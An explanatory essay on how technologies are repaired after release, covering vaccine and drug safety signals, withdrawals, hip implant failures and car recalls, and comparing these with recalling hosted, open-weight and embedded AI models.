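# Repairing Technologies After Release: Recalls, Monitoring and Redress, from Thalidomide to AI Models

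## What repairing a technology after release involves

Some of a technology's harms become visible only after many people have started using it. Repair after release means finding those harms, reducing them and making amends to the people already hurt. Drug regulators, carmakers and software companies all do this, under rules that mostly date from the 1960s or later. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, prompted many of the early rules. AI developers now face the same task with products that are sometimes much easier to change than a drug or a car, though some cannot be recalled.

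RotaShield, a vaccine for infants, went through the whole process in about four years. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licensed it on August 31, 1998 as the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea and at that time killed about 600,000 young children a year worldwide. By early July 1999, federal officials had received 15 reports of vaccinated infants with intussusception, a blockage in which one part of the bowel folds into another. All 15 recovered, though at least eight needed surgery. On July 16, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, asked doctors to temporarily stop giving the vaccine. The manufacturer, Wyeth, took it off the market in October.

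### The steps of a repair

Every repair begins with somebody noticing the harm. The RotaShield reports came through the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), where doctors, manufacturers and parents can report illness after vaccination. Officials noticed a signal, meaning a pattern that suggests a product may be causing harm. VAERS had received four reports of intussusception after other vaccines in the previous eight years, then received ten after RotaShield in under six months. Most of the ten were about infants who fell ill within a week of a dose. Even so, only about half of the cases reached the system, according to CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* (2004).

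Investigators must also establish what caused the harm, and here the raw count proved very little. Infants develop intussusception without any vaccine, at a rate in New York of 51 cases per 100,000 infants per year. Wyeth estimated that doctors had given 1.5 million doses, so 14 to 16 cases would be expected by chance in the week after a dose. VAERS had 11 for the matching period. In CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* (1999), officials said they were still concerned because many cases went unreported and early data from a Californian health plan and from Minnesota also suggested a higher risk, though neither dataset was large enough to be conclusive. Two larger studies later provided proof. One compared 429 infants who had had intussusception with 1,763 who had not, and found the risk 37 times higher three to seven days after a first dose. The other followed 463,277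 children and found a 30-fold increase.

CDC decided to act before it had that proof. Most of the country was four to six months away from its rotavirus season and better data were due within months, so a pause would do little harm. Dropping the vaccine for good was a harder decision. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* says one reason its expert advisers did so was that they believed oral rehydration could prevent most of the severe complications of rotavirus in the United States. The balance of risks was different in poorer countries, where the disease killed far more children. Yet *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* (Yen, Healy and colleagues, 2016) reports that some of these countries were reluctant even to test a vaccine that the United States had given up.

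A correction then has to reach the people who have the product. Doctors could return unused vials, but nobody could take back a dose a child had already swallowed. The correction for those families was information about the symptoms, which CDC listed, telling parents to call a doctor promptly if they saw them. The extra risk disappeared within three weeks of a dose, which made the task much smaller than for a product that stays dangerous for years.

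Compensation took longest. Congress had created a fund in 1986 to pay families of children injured by vaccines, as an alternative to suing. The Health Resources and Services Administration added intussusception to the fund's list of recognised injuries, which made claims easier (*New Final Rule Adds Intussusception as Compensable Vaccine Injury*, 2002). The change took effect in August 2002, almost three years after Wyeth withdrew the vaccine. By then the FDA also required makers of new rotavirus vaccines to run trials large enough to rule out a risk of RotaShield's size.

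### Why testing before release misses harms

Before release, RotaShield's developers had seen a hint that the vaccine might cause intussusception. Across 27 trials of several candidate rotavirus vaccines, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed the condition, compared with one of 4,633 infants who received a placebo. Chance could easily explain a difference that small. Only about 7,000 of the infants had received RotaShield itself, and the CDC later estimated that it caused one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants. At that rate, the trials would be expected to produce only about one extra case.

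Statisticians estimate this limit with a shortcut called the rule of three. If a harm affects each user independently with probability p, the chance that a trial of n people contains no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5%, the usual threshold, gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If researchers see no harm in 3,000 people, the true rate may still be about 1 in 1,000. A harm that affects 1 person in 10,000 would injure about 1,000 of 10 million users, but it has a 74% chance (0.9999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times) of not appearing in that trial.

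Drug companies use the rule routinely. When a side effect first surfaces after approval, regulators' guidance is to estimate its frequency from the size of the trials, as 3/n, rather than from the number of reports received. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* acknowledges that the result can overstate how common the effect is.

Most medicines reach the market after fewer than 2,000 people have taken them. Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, examined 498 medicines that the EU approved between 2011 and 2023. The median number of people who had taken a medicine before approval was 333 for rare-disease medicines, 1,787 for all others and 9,772 for vaccines considered separately. The overall median has fallen from about 1,900 in 2011 to generally below 900 since 2017. Merck ran an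 unusually large trial for RotaTeq, a later rotavirus vaccine, enrolling about 70,000 infants in 11 countries and giving half of them the vaccine.

| People who received the product before release | Highest rate still plausible if none was harmed | Chance that a 1-in-10,000 harm never appears |
|---|---|---|
| 333 (median, EU rare-disease medicines) | 1 in 110 | 97% |
| 1,787 (median, other EU medicines) | 1 in 600 | 84% |
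| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 74% |
| 9,772 (median, EU vaccines) | 1 in 3,300 | 38% |
| 35,000 (vaccinated half of the RotaTeq trial) | 1 in 11,700 | 3% |

After a case is detected, it can still be hard to tell whether the product caused it. Heyse, Kuter and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*, expected about eight cases of intussusception among 60,000 infants even if RotaTeq caused none. With so few cases, the trial could rule out a tenfold increase in risk but not a doubling. Their simulations suggested that a vaccine as risky as RotaShield would have triggered the stopping rule 85% to 91% of the time, so the design suited its main purpose. RotaTeq passed, as did a rival vaccine, Rotarix, in a trial of similar size.

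A harm found after release does not always justify withdrawing the product. Studies in several countries found that both vaccines cause intussusception after all, at a rate that Yen and colleagues put at about one to six extra cases per 100,000 infants. Governments kept using them. In Mexico, vaccinating one year's newborns with Rotarix prevented an estimated 663 deaths and caused two.

Larger trials do not help detect latent harm, which appears or becomes recognisable only long after exposure. Under the international guideline, medicines that patients take for years need a full year's data on only 100 people. The rule of three also depends on trial participants resembling the people who will use the product later, and often they do not.

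### The Collingridge dilemma

Trial size is one part of a wider difficulty that the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to say what needs changing. By the time they do, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Businesses have invested in the technology and users have arranged their lives around it, so both have reasons to resist changing it.

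Collingridge proposed keeping technologies correctable, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the dilemma. This meant choosing designs that people can change cheaply if they turn out to be mistaken, and then continuing to look for mistakes. He recommended holding several technical options open so that nobody depends on a single one. He also favoured systems that still perform tolerably despite errors, and many small units over a few huge ones with specialised, expensive infrastructure. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma constantly but engage much less with the remedies.

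*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, treats the dilemma as real but points to forty years in which rich democracies managed many technological risks fairly well. One reason is that new technologies often do harm by old mechanisms. A new kind of engine still emits pollutants that chemists understand, so regulators need not wait for a disaster to know what to measure. Civil aviation, by contrast, is safe because a limited number of competent operators run standardised equipment with layers of backup. Control has gone worse where the causal mechanism was new, where the harm depended on how people behaved, or where the technology was a broad capability with no definite use. General-purpose AI seems to fit at least the last two descriptions. Regulators typically let millions of dirty cars onto the road before cleaning them up, so even the good record counts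 as a success only if the damage in the meantime is reversible.

### Recall, withdrawal and correction

The terms for repair are used inconsistently, so it helps to define three of them. A recall retrieves, repairs or disables products that users already have. A withdrawal stops further supply, whatever happens to the products already in use. Correction is the broad term for any change after release that reduces a harm, such as a warning, restriction, repair or shutdown.

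EU product-safety law makes nearly the same distinction, using "recall" for products that consumers already have and "withdrawal" for products still in the supply chain. American usage is looser. *What Is (and Isn't) a Product Recall?* (Astvansh, Antia and Tellis, 2024) lists five terms that FDA applies to seemingly similar events: "recall", "correction", "market withdrawal", "routine servicing" and "stock recovery". Under FDA's regulations, a repair on the spot can count as a recall, while a "market withdrawal" involves a minor violation or none, even if the company takes the product back. FDA (1999) recorded a withdrawal of RotaShield, and CDC wrote five years later that the manufacturer had recalled the vaccine. Both words fit, since Wyeth stopped supply and, according to an earlier CDC web page, *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, asked for the immediate return of all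 doses.

The word a company uses for a recall can affect safety. Officials at Canada's food inspection agency told Astvansh and colleagues that companies seem to like the term "recall" least, and that avoiding it could lead consumers to underestimate the danger.

The definitions of recall and withdrawal for AI are newer and still awkward. The EU AI Act now lets European authorities order either measure. Its 2021 draft defined recall as getting an AI system returned to its provider, which makes little sense for software that never left the provider's computers. The final 2024 text adds taking the system out of service or disabling its use. It defines withdrawal as keeping a system that is in the supply chain from reaching the market.

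Scholars of AI ethics proposed a broader definition of recall in 2023: any action taken to avoid harm by temporarily or permanently stopping people from using a faulty AI system. This definition treats withdrawal as a kind of recall. That causes no problem for a chatbot, because switching off the service ends both supply and use. The definition works badly for a model that people have downloaded, because the developer can withdraw the file from its website while every existing copy keeps working.

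### How AI reaches users

Most people use AI as a hosted model, which runs on computers controlled by its developer or a cloud partner and answers requests sent over the internet. Users never hold the model itself, so the developer can change it for everyone within minutes by adding a filter, restoring an earlier version (a rollback) or shutting it down. This almost eliminates the problem of low completion rates in recalls of physical products, where the completion rate is the share of recalled units that have been repaired, returned or disabled. Restrictions limited to one country are less effective, because users can often get round them with a virtual private network, which disguises their location. Changing the model also does nothing about advice people have already followed or decisions an organisation has already made with it. Those call for redress, which means reversing the decisions,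 repaying money or paying compensation.

An open-weight model reaches users as a file of parameters, the numbers produced by training. Anyone can download it, run it on their own machines, alter it and pass it on. If the developer finds a fault, it can publish a better version and ask people to switch, but it cannot replace the old copies and usually has no list of who holds them. Collingridge might still have liked that users of a downloaded model do not depend on one supplier, and that those with the skill can find and fix faults the developer ignores.

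Manufacturers also build AI into devices such as cars, watches and medical equipment. If the device is online, the manufacturer can repair the AI by sending an update, though some owners will put off installing it. Otherwise, somebody has to bring the device in or a technician has to visit, as with a faulty brake. Manufacturers tend to have sales or registration records, so they can often find the owners, while the developer of a downloaded model usually cannot find its users.

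One model can reach users by several of these routes. A company may download an open-weight model and offer it to its own customers as a hosted service, or a carmaker may install it in a dashboard. The original developer cannot repair those versions directly, but the company and the carmaker can if they learn of the fault.

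## Drugs and implants: finding harms that trials missed, from 1961

Modern drug monitoring grew out of the thalidomide disaster. The German company Chemie Grünenthal launched the drug as a sedative in the late 1950s, and doctors soon found it also relieved morning sickness. It went on sale in 46 countries, and some doctors gave pregnant patients free samples. According to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, advertisements called the drug completely safe until November 1961.

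Two doctors noticed the damage at about the same time. In Australia, William McBride wrote to *The Lancet* that about 1.5% of babies normally had malformations, but up to 20% did when the mother had taken thalidomide. In Germany, Widukind Lenz raised the same suspicion at a medical meeting and a newspaper reported it, as *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance* recounts. The defects, mainly limbs whose long bones had not developed, were obvious at birth and otherwise rare. Most countries stopped sales in 1961 and 1962. By then about 10,000 affected children had been born, according to *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil*. The United States largely avoided the harm because Frances Kelsey, the drug's reviewer at the FDA, doubted its safety and did not approve it.

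Neither McBride nor Lenz worked for a monitoring scheme, but governments now tried to make observations like theirs routine. By 1965 Britain had the Yellow Card scheme, under which the chairman of its drug safety committee asked doctors and dentists to report any unexpected reaction. *Pharmacovigilance in High-Income Countries* adds that the law now requires companies to report reactions, and that new medicines carry a black triangle to show that regulators want reports of every suspected reaction. Members of the public can also report reactions.

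British legislation followed more slowly. Parliament passed the Medicines Act in 1968. It took effect in 1971 and covered only new drugs. Thousands of older drugs stayed in use without further review, and the committee that eventually checked them did not finish until 1990, according to *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos*.

### DES: a harm that took a generation to appear

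Thalidomide's effects were visible within months of the mother taking it. Diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, harmed the daughters of women who took it, and the harm took 14 years or more to appear.

American doctors began using DES in 1941 and came to prescribe it mostly to prevent miscarriage, because two Harvard researchers had theorised that low oestrogen caused pregnancies to fail. In 1953, one of the first randomised trials in medicine found that DES did not prevent miscarriage. *Like mother, like daughter, like granddaughter* reports that doctors overlooked the result because the theory was so widely accepted. An estimated two to four million pregnant women took DES or similar drugs.

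Between 1966 and 1969, one Boston hospital treated seven women aged 15 to 22 for adenocarcinoma, a cancer of gland-like cells, mostly in the vagina. *Vaginal Adenocarcinoma* describes the cluster, which was startling because vaginal cancer is rare, usually of another type, and mostly affects women over 50. In 1971 the gynaecologist Arthur Herbst and colleagues linked the cancers to DES taken by the patients' mothers. The drug was withdrawn from the US market for pregnant women that year, but it stayed in use in some other countries into the 1980s.

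About 1 in 750 exposed daughters developed the cancer, according to *A complete durable response of vaginal clear cell carcinoma with pembrolizumab*. An ordinary trial could have detected a risk that high, but only by following the daughters for two decades. Among 3,000 exposed daughters, researchers would have expected four cases, and the chance of seeing none would have been about 2%. Voluntary reporting was not much better suited to finding the link, because a doctor treating a teenager for cancer had little reason to ask what her mother took while pregnant. The link was discovered largely because the cancer was so unusual at that age. DES daughters also have a slightly higher risk of breast cancer, but that increase is far harder to notice because so many women develop breast cancer anyway.

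Taking DES off the market did not help the women already exposed. Most of those who developed vaginal cancer were diagnosed between the ages of 14 and 22, but a 2017 review of 420 cases found a small second peak at 42. *Cancer of the vagina* (2021) recommends yearly smear tests with extra sampling, close visual examination and mammograms for women who were exposed or think they may have been. CDC researchers were still measuring the risk half a century after Herbst's discovery. *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women* (White, Weir and colleagues, 2022) found higher rates among women born in the DES era, between 1947 and 1971, than among women born earlier. The comparison is imprecise because it used year of birth as a stand-in for exposure, and most women born in those years had never been exposed.

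### How analysts compute a signal

Once a reporting scheme is running, it collects far more reports than anybody can weigh one by one. Raw counts mislead, because a popular drug attracts many reports of everything. Analysts therefore ask whether one reaction makes up an unusually large share of a drug's reports. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed a simple measure of this using the Yellow Card database. It starts from a table with four cells:

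| Number of reports | The reaction in question | All other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| The drug in question | a = 20 | b = 380 |
| All other drugs | c = 100 | d = 19,900 |

The proportional reporting ratio is

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]

Here the reaction accounts for 20 of the drug's 400 reports, or 5%. For all other drugs it accounts for 100 of 20,000 reports, or 0.5%. The ratio is 10. If the reaction had made up the same share of this drug's reports as it did for other drugs, there would have been about two reports of it instead of 20.

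Evans and colleagues required at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the table departs from what chance alone would tend to produce, and here it is about 136. Some analysts also require the 95% confidence interval to lie entirely above 1, as in *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs*. The interval in this example runs from about 6 to 16, so the drug would pass that test too.

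A high ratio does not prove that the drug caused the reaction. Evans and colleagues applied their thresholds to 15 newly marketed drugs and got 481 signals. Of these, 70% were known side effects and 13% probably came from the disease under treatment. The remaining 17%, about 80 signals, needed further investigation. A ratio can also rise because news coverage of a suspected side effect prompts doctors to report it.

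The PRR can also fall for irrelevant reasons. If a scare about headaches doubles the drug's total to 800 reports, the 20 reports in question become 2.5% of the total and the PRR drops to 5, even though the reaction happens as often as before. The ratio also doesn't measure the size of a patient's risk. *Disproportionality Analysis of the Five Most Widespread Neurological Effects of COVID-19 Vaccines* points out that the database includes only people who had a suspected reaction, so it doesn't show how many took the product without trouble.

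Most adverse drug reactions are never reported to official schemes. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) collected 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for reactions and then checked how many had been reported. In the median study, 94% had gone unreported. For serious reactions, the figure was 80% in general practice but still 95% in hospitals.

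Under-reporting distorts the PRR less than a simple count. If doctors reported 6% of every reaction to every drug, the ratio would be unaffected, though the 20 cases in the example would stand for more than 300. But real reporting is uneven, because doctors are more likely to report a reaction if the drug is new, the event is unusual, or they already suspect a connection.

Underreporting appears to persist. In 2025, *Hospital Pharmacists' Perspectives on Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting* still cited research putting the unreported share as high as 95%, and described developing countries as further behind in building monitoring systems. In *Rethinking ADR reporting in clinical practice*, an episode of the podcast Drug Safety Matters, the Swedish physician Mikael Hoffmann argues that campaigns to increase reporting fail because a report does nothing for the patient being treated. He would make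 it easier to document reactions in the patient's own electronic record, where the information helps with that patient's care. That seems more likely to work than another reminder to fill in forms, though doctors would still have to suspect the drug.

### Vioxx

The harm from Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck sold from 1999, was hard to detect mainly because doctors were unlikely to suspect the drug. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor whose patient had one would not naturally blame a painkiller.

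Vioxx (rofecoxib) belonged to a new class of painkillers designed to avoid the stomach damage that older anti-inflammatories cause. Merck tested this in a trial called VIGOR, which gave 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis either 50 mg of Vioxx a day or naproxen, an older painkiller. Vioxx roughly halved the number of serious stomach and bowel problems, but about 20 people taking it (0.5%) had heart attacks, compared with about four (0.1%) on naproxen. The FDA received the results in June 2000.

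This difference could mean that Vioxx causes heart attacks or that naproxen prevents them, as aspirin does. The investigators favoured the second explanation. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* explains that the trial could not show which was right, because no group had taken a placebo. People should have been more worried than they were, because naproxen would have had to prevent four out of five heart attacks to account for the whole difference, far more than aspirin does. But there were so few heart attacks that the true ratio between the groups could have been much smaller than five.

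In February 2001 the FDA prepared two reports on possible heart risks. Outside scientists urged it to ask for another safety trial, but it did not, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. Warnings about heart attack and stroke went onto the label in April 2002, 22 months after the agency received the VIGOR results, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*

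The proof came from APPROVe, a trial Merck ran to find out whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the bowel that sometimes turn into cancer. Patients on 25 mg of Vioxx, half the VIGOR dose, had about twice as many heart attacks as those on a placebo, according to *Review of the cardiovascular safety of COXIBs compared to NSAIDS*. The extra risk emerged after 18 months of use. Because the comparison group took a placebo, naproxen could not explain the difference. Merck withdrew the drug on September 30, 2004.

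Estimates of the harm vary widely. David Graham, a safety scientist at the FDA, told a Senate committee that November that as many as 139,000 Americans might have suffered serious side effects and that 30% to 40% of them, or roughly 42,000 to 56,000 people, had probably died, the Los Angeles Times (2004) reported. HealthDay's *FDA, Drug Industry Under Fire on Safety* (2004) gave his upper figure as 160,000 heart attacks and strokes. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* gives a worldwide figure of 1.3 million, calculated by multiplying the 16 extra events per 1,000 patients seen in APPROVe by the 80 million people who ever took the drug. That is probably much too high, because many of the 80 million would have taken it only briefly. All of these estimates come from multiplying a rate by a population, because a heart attack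 caused by Vioxx looks like any other and the victims could not be counted directly.

The hearing was mostly about who had known what. Graham called the episode "a profound regulatory failure" and said the FDA could not protect the country from another one. He had led a study of 1.39 million patients of Kaiser Permanente, an American health plan, including 26,748 who took Vioxx. He found that high doses tripled the risk of heart attack and sudden cardiac death. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chaired the committee, said FDA officials had "silenced" Graham weeks before the withdrawal, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*. The officials defended their record.

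Merck's president, Raymond Gilmartin, said the company had acted within four days of learning of the new findings, News On 6 reported. His statement covers only the last step, and documents from later lawsuits raised harder questions about the earlier years. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* describes a published Merck trial that left out some participants' deaths. The trial report's first author said that Merck had designed, funded and run the trial and written the first draft, and that he had relied on the heart data the company gave him. This is good evidence that journals gave doctors too favorable a view of the drug, but it does not settle whether Merck's managers believed the naproxen explanation. The FDA's position is easier to judge, because it had the VIGOR figures from June 2000 and did not ask for the placebo comparison that could have explained them.

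### Searching health records after 2007

Graham's study had shown that ordinary medical records could reveal a risk that individual doctors could not see. Congress built on that approach in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, passed partly in response to Vioxx. The act let the FDA require companies to study a drug's risks after approval and to submit a risk management plan for a dangerous drug. It also ordered the agency to build a system to actively look for harm, which the FDA named Sentinel.

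The FDA can make a company run a study only after deciding that incoming reports and Sentinel cannot answer the question. It can require a clinical trial, which is slower and more expensive, only after deciding that a study would not be enough. Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025) describes these rules and what the FDA did with the system from 2022 to 2024. The centre runs Sentinel and wrote the assessment with the FDA, so it is a self-assessment, though fairly candid about what the system cannot do.

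Sentinel has no central store of patient records. Insurers and health systems keep their own data and convert them into a shared format, removing or masking details that directly identify patients. To check, for example, whether a drug raises the risk of serious infection, the operations centre sends every organisation the same computer program. Each organisation runs it on its own machines and returns summary results that do not identify patients, which the centre then combines. Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works* explains that the shared format saves staff from writing a new program for every study. As of April 2024, the network covered 128.7 million people whose records were still being updated. Unlike a reporting scheme, it includes people who took a drug without harm, so analysts can calculate how often harm occurs.

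The FDA advanced 86 studies through Sentinel in those three years. They contributed to one product withdrawal and four label changes, and 17 of them helped the agency conclude that no action was needed. One of the label changes began with a doctor's published report of a single infant whose blood sugar fell dangerously low on nadolol, a beta-blocker. The FDA then used Sentinel to find out how often children took beta-blockers and how often those children had dangerously low blood sugar. It combined the results with other evidence and changed the warnings for the whole class.

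Regulators can also loosen corrections. From 2015, a risk plan required regular blood tests, and paperwork to document them, for patients taking clozapine, an antipsychotic that can destroy white blood cells. The FDA ended the plan in June 2025 after a review based partly on Sentinel data on how often patients had the tests and how often their white cell counts fell.

The FDA also uses Sentinel to search for harms that nobody has suggested, scanning a wide range of diagnoses for any that occur unusually often after people take a drug. This has produced little so far. In a 2022 pilot on semaglutide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug, the alerts described in the assessment were for familiar problems such as nausea, or for conditions that patients were likely to have anyway. Two alerts from other searches led to further inquiry, and the FDA closed both at an early stage. The FDA has since warned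 of a rare eye condition with GLP-1 drugs, the class that includes semaglutide, according to RAPS's *Senate HELP to vote on Overton, FDA shelves CNPV, and more*. The pilot's listed alerts do not include that condition. One such case is weak evidence about the method in general, but rare harms remain difficult to detect even with records this large.

Between 2022 and 2024 the FDA judged Sentinel inadequate for 134 safety concerns, nearly all of which it had identified before approving the drugs. Insurance claims record that a patient had a test but often omit the result. Leaving aside open-ended questions about pregnancy, missing clinical data of this kind affected 60 concerns. In 43 cases the billing codes could not reliably identify the condition, and in 25 the records did not follow patients for long enough.

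Another drug like DES, whose harms appeared years after birth, would still be hard to catch. Sentinel links 11.8 million births to the mothers' records, which should help detect defects visible at birth. But its data begin in 2000, so the oldest children in it are in their mid-twenties, and many families will have changed insurers since the birth.

### How long it takes to withdraw a drug

A product can stay on sale for years after its danger is recognised. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, searched regulators' websites, World Health Organization lists, medical databases and textbooks for medicines withdrawn because of side effects. They left out herbal and non-prescription products and those withdrawn for commercial reasons. One drug was first withdrawn in 1938, and the other withdrawals ran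 from 1953 to 2013. Liver damage was the most common reason, and deaths were among the reasons for a quarter of the withdrawals.

| Median interval | All 462 products | Launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first published report of the reaction | 8 years | 4 years |
| First report to first withdrawal anywhere | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal anywhere | 18 years | 10 years |

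Some of the improvement in the post-1960 figures is probably real, but part of it comes from how the sample was built. A drug launched in 2005 could enter the study only if it was withdrawn within about eight years, so recent drugs with slow withdrawals are missing. Even with this bias toward short delays, Onakpoya and colleagues found no consistent fall in the delay from report to withdrawal among drugs launched after 1960, and faster first reports did not lead to faster action.

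Some of the delay may be reasonable, because the evidence was often weak. In 71% of cases, the best evidence before withdrawal was individual case reports. Acting on those alone risks withdrawing a useful drug, but waiting for a proper study leaves patients exposed to possible harm. The share fell to 35% for drugs launched from 2000 to 2008, though that group contained only 26 products.

Countries also disagreed about which products to withdraw. Only 43 of the 462 products came off the market worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in just one country. African countries withdrew the fewest, with 63 products across 54 countries, compared with 309 across 50 countries in Europe. Onakpoya and colleagues largely blame weak regulators, citing a World Health Organization finding that 39% of African nations lacked adequate regulatory capacity. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because it assumes that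 a drug withdrawn in one country should have been withdrawn across the continent, and some of these drugs may never have been sold in many of those countries. But these problems do not as easily explain why African countries also tended to act later after the first report than countries in Europe or North America.

### Hip implants

A patient can stop taking a drug, but removing a faulty artificial hip requires an operation. In July 2003 DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, introduced the Articular Surface Replacement (ASR), an artificial hip in which a metal ball moves against a metal cup. About 93,000 people received one. As the surfaces wore, they released tiny particles of cobalt and chromium, which could inflame and destroy the surrounding tissue. Some patients had unexplained pain, while others felt nothing as the joint failed.

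Joint registries exposed the problem. A registry records each hip operation, the model used and any later revision, meaning surgery to replace some or all of the implant. Because it covers successful hips as well as failures, researchers can use it to compare models. Australia's registry reported high revision rates for the ASR in 2007 and 2008, according to *Framing the failure of medical implants*. The ASR was used in resurfacing operations, which cap the thigh bone instead of replacing its head. *Long-Term Outcomes of Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) Implant in Hip Arthroplasty* reports that 10.9% of ASR resurfacings in the registry needed revision within five years, compared with 4% for other resurfacing implants, and that the confidence intervals were far apart.

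The British registry later found a rate of 7.5% at three years, compared with an official British benchmark of 10% at ten years, or roughly 1% a year. DePuy withdrew the implant on August 26, 2010, according to *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants*. The registries had detected the problem, but surgeons could still fit ASR hips for about three years after the first Australian warning.

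Patients who already had the implant were offered check-ups, blood tests for metal and, in some cases, revision surgery. In *Assessment of Patients with a DePuy ASR Metal-on-Metal Hip Replacement*, Fernández-Valencia, Gallart and colleagues (2014) followed 83 of the implants at a Barcelona hospital for an average of 2.9 years. Eight needed revision because of lasting pain, high metal levels or both. High metal levels did not correlate with failure in this group, although doctors were using those levels to help decide whom to operate on. With only eight failures, the study could easily have missed a real connection.

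Removing every ASR hip would have been a mistake, because replacing an implant is risky. Surgeons have to cut through tissue that the metal may already have damaged, then fix a new implant into what remains. *Outcomes After Metal-on-metal Hip Revision Surgery Depend on the Reason for Failure* reports that in early studies of patients whose hips were revised because of metal debris, about half had major complications and more than a third needed another operation. Those studies were small and may have included the worst cases, but the risk was serious enough that a patient with a working hip could be better off keeping it. Surgeons worldwide have fitted about 1.5 million large metal-on-metal hips of various makes, and at least 80% were still in place when the paper appeared. For most of those patients, the remedy was regular monitoring, with surgery only if the hip began to fail.

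## Cars and consumer goods: recalls and how many owners they reach, from 1966

A faulty car is easier to repair than a faulty hip implant, because a mechanic can usually replace the part in a few hours and the work rarely puts the owner at risk. Getting owners to bring their cars in is harder. In the United States, more than a third of recalled cars are still unrepaired about 15 months after the fix becomes available.

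### The laws of 1966, 1972 and 1974

Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in September 1966, the year after Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* accused carmakers of neglecting safety. The act let the government set safety standards for new vehicles. It also required a manufacturer that found a safety defect to notify buyers by certified mail, but not to fix the defect, so owners could have to pay for the repair themselves. Amendments in 1974 required the manufacturer to repair the car free of charge, replace it or refund the price. This duty originally lasted eight years from the first sale and now lasts 15.

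The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) enforces these rules. Unlike the FDA with drugs, it does not approve vehicles before companies build them (Congressional Research Service, *Motor Vehicle Safety*), so vehicle safety depends more on finding faults later.

The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 created the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which oversees thousands of types of products, from toys to off-road vehicles. According to *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers must tell the commission immediately if they have information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or carries an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. They must report even if nobody has proved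 that the defect hurt someone.

### How a car recall works

A recall often starts with drivers complaining to a dealer, the manufacturer or NHTSA. The agency's investigators look for similar complaints. They can demand the company's records, inspect crashed cars and run tests. If they find a defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk, they ask the company to recall the vehicles. NHTSA can order a recall if the company refuses, and the company can fight the order in court. Few cases get that far, because manufacturers usually decide to recall vehicles without being ordered to.

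Once a manufacturer decides that a vehicle has a safety defect, it has five working days to report the defect to NHTSA, according to GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2024). Within 60 days of filing that report, it must send every registered owner a letter by first-class mail. NHTSA reviews the letter in draft. The letter describes the defect, the danger and the free repair, which a franchised dealer does. If the company has no fix yet, it must still write within 60 days, then write again when the fix is ready.

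The manufacturer reports its progress to NHTSA for eight quarters and then annually for three years. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) gives the formula the agency applies to these figures:

Completion rate = vehicles remedied / (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable)

Suppose a company recalls 100,000 cars, repairs 60,000 and reports that 10,000 have been scrapped or exported. The completion rate leaves out those 10,000, so it is 60,000/90,000, or 67%. Cars that a dealer inspected and found sound also count as remedied. The method is reasonable, since nobody needs to repair a scrapped car, but it relies on manufacturers' counts that NHTSA cannot independently check.

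NHTSA can order a company to send more recall letters, but it cannot make owners respond. Federal law bars dealers from selling new cars with unrepaired recalls and rental companies from renting out cars with them. Used-car dealers can still sell cars with unrepaired recalls.

### The Pinto, Firestone tyres and the GM ignition switch

The Ford Pinto was an early test of the free-repair rule. Its fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, where a collision from behind could rupture it and start a fire. NHTSA opened an investigation after a magazine exposé in 1977 and made an initial finding of a defect in May 1978. That June, days before a public hearing, Ford recalled 1.5 million cars to fit a protective shield and a better filler pipe. It was the largest car recall at the time. By then, investigators had linked 27 deaths to Pinto fires.

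Ford argued that the Pinto met the federal standards of its day, and the standard for fuel leaks in rear-end crashes did not apply until the 1977 models. But the law treats a safety defect separately from a breach of a standard, so NHTSA could pursue cars that had complied with every rule when Ford built them. The case mainly changed how people understood the existing law.

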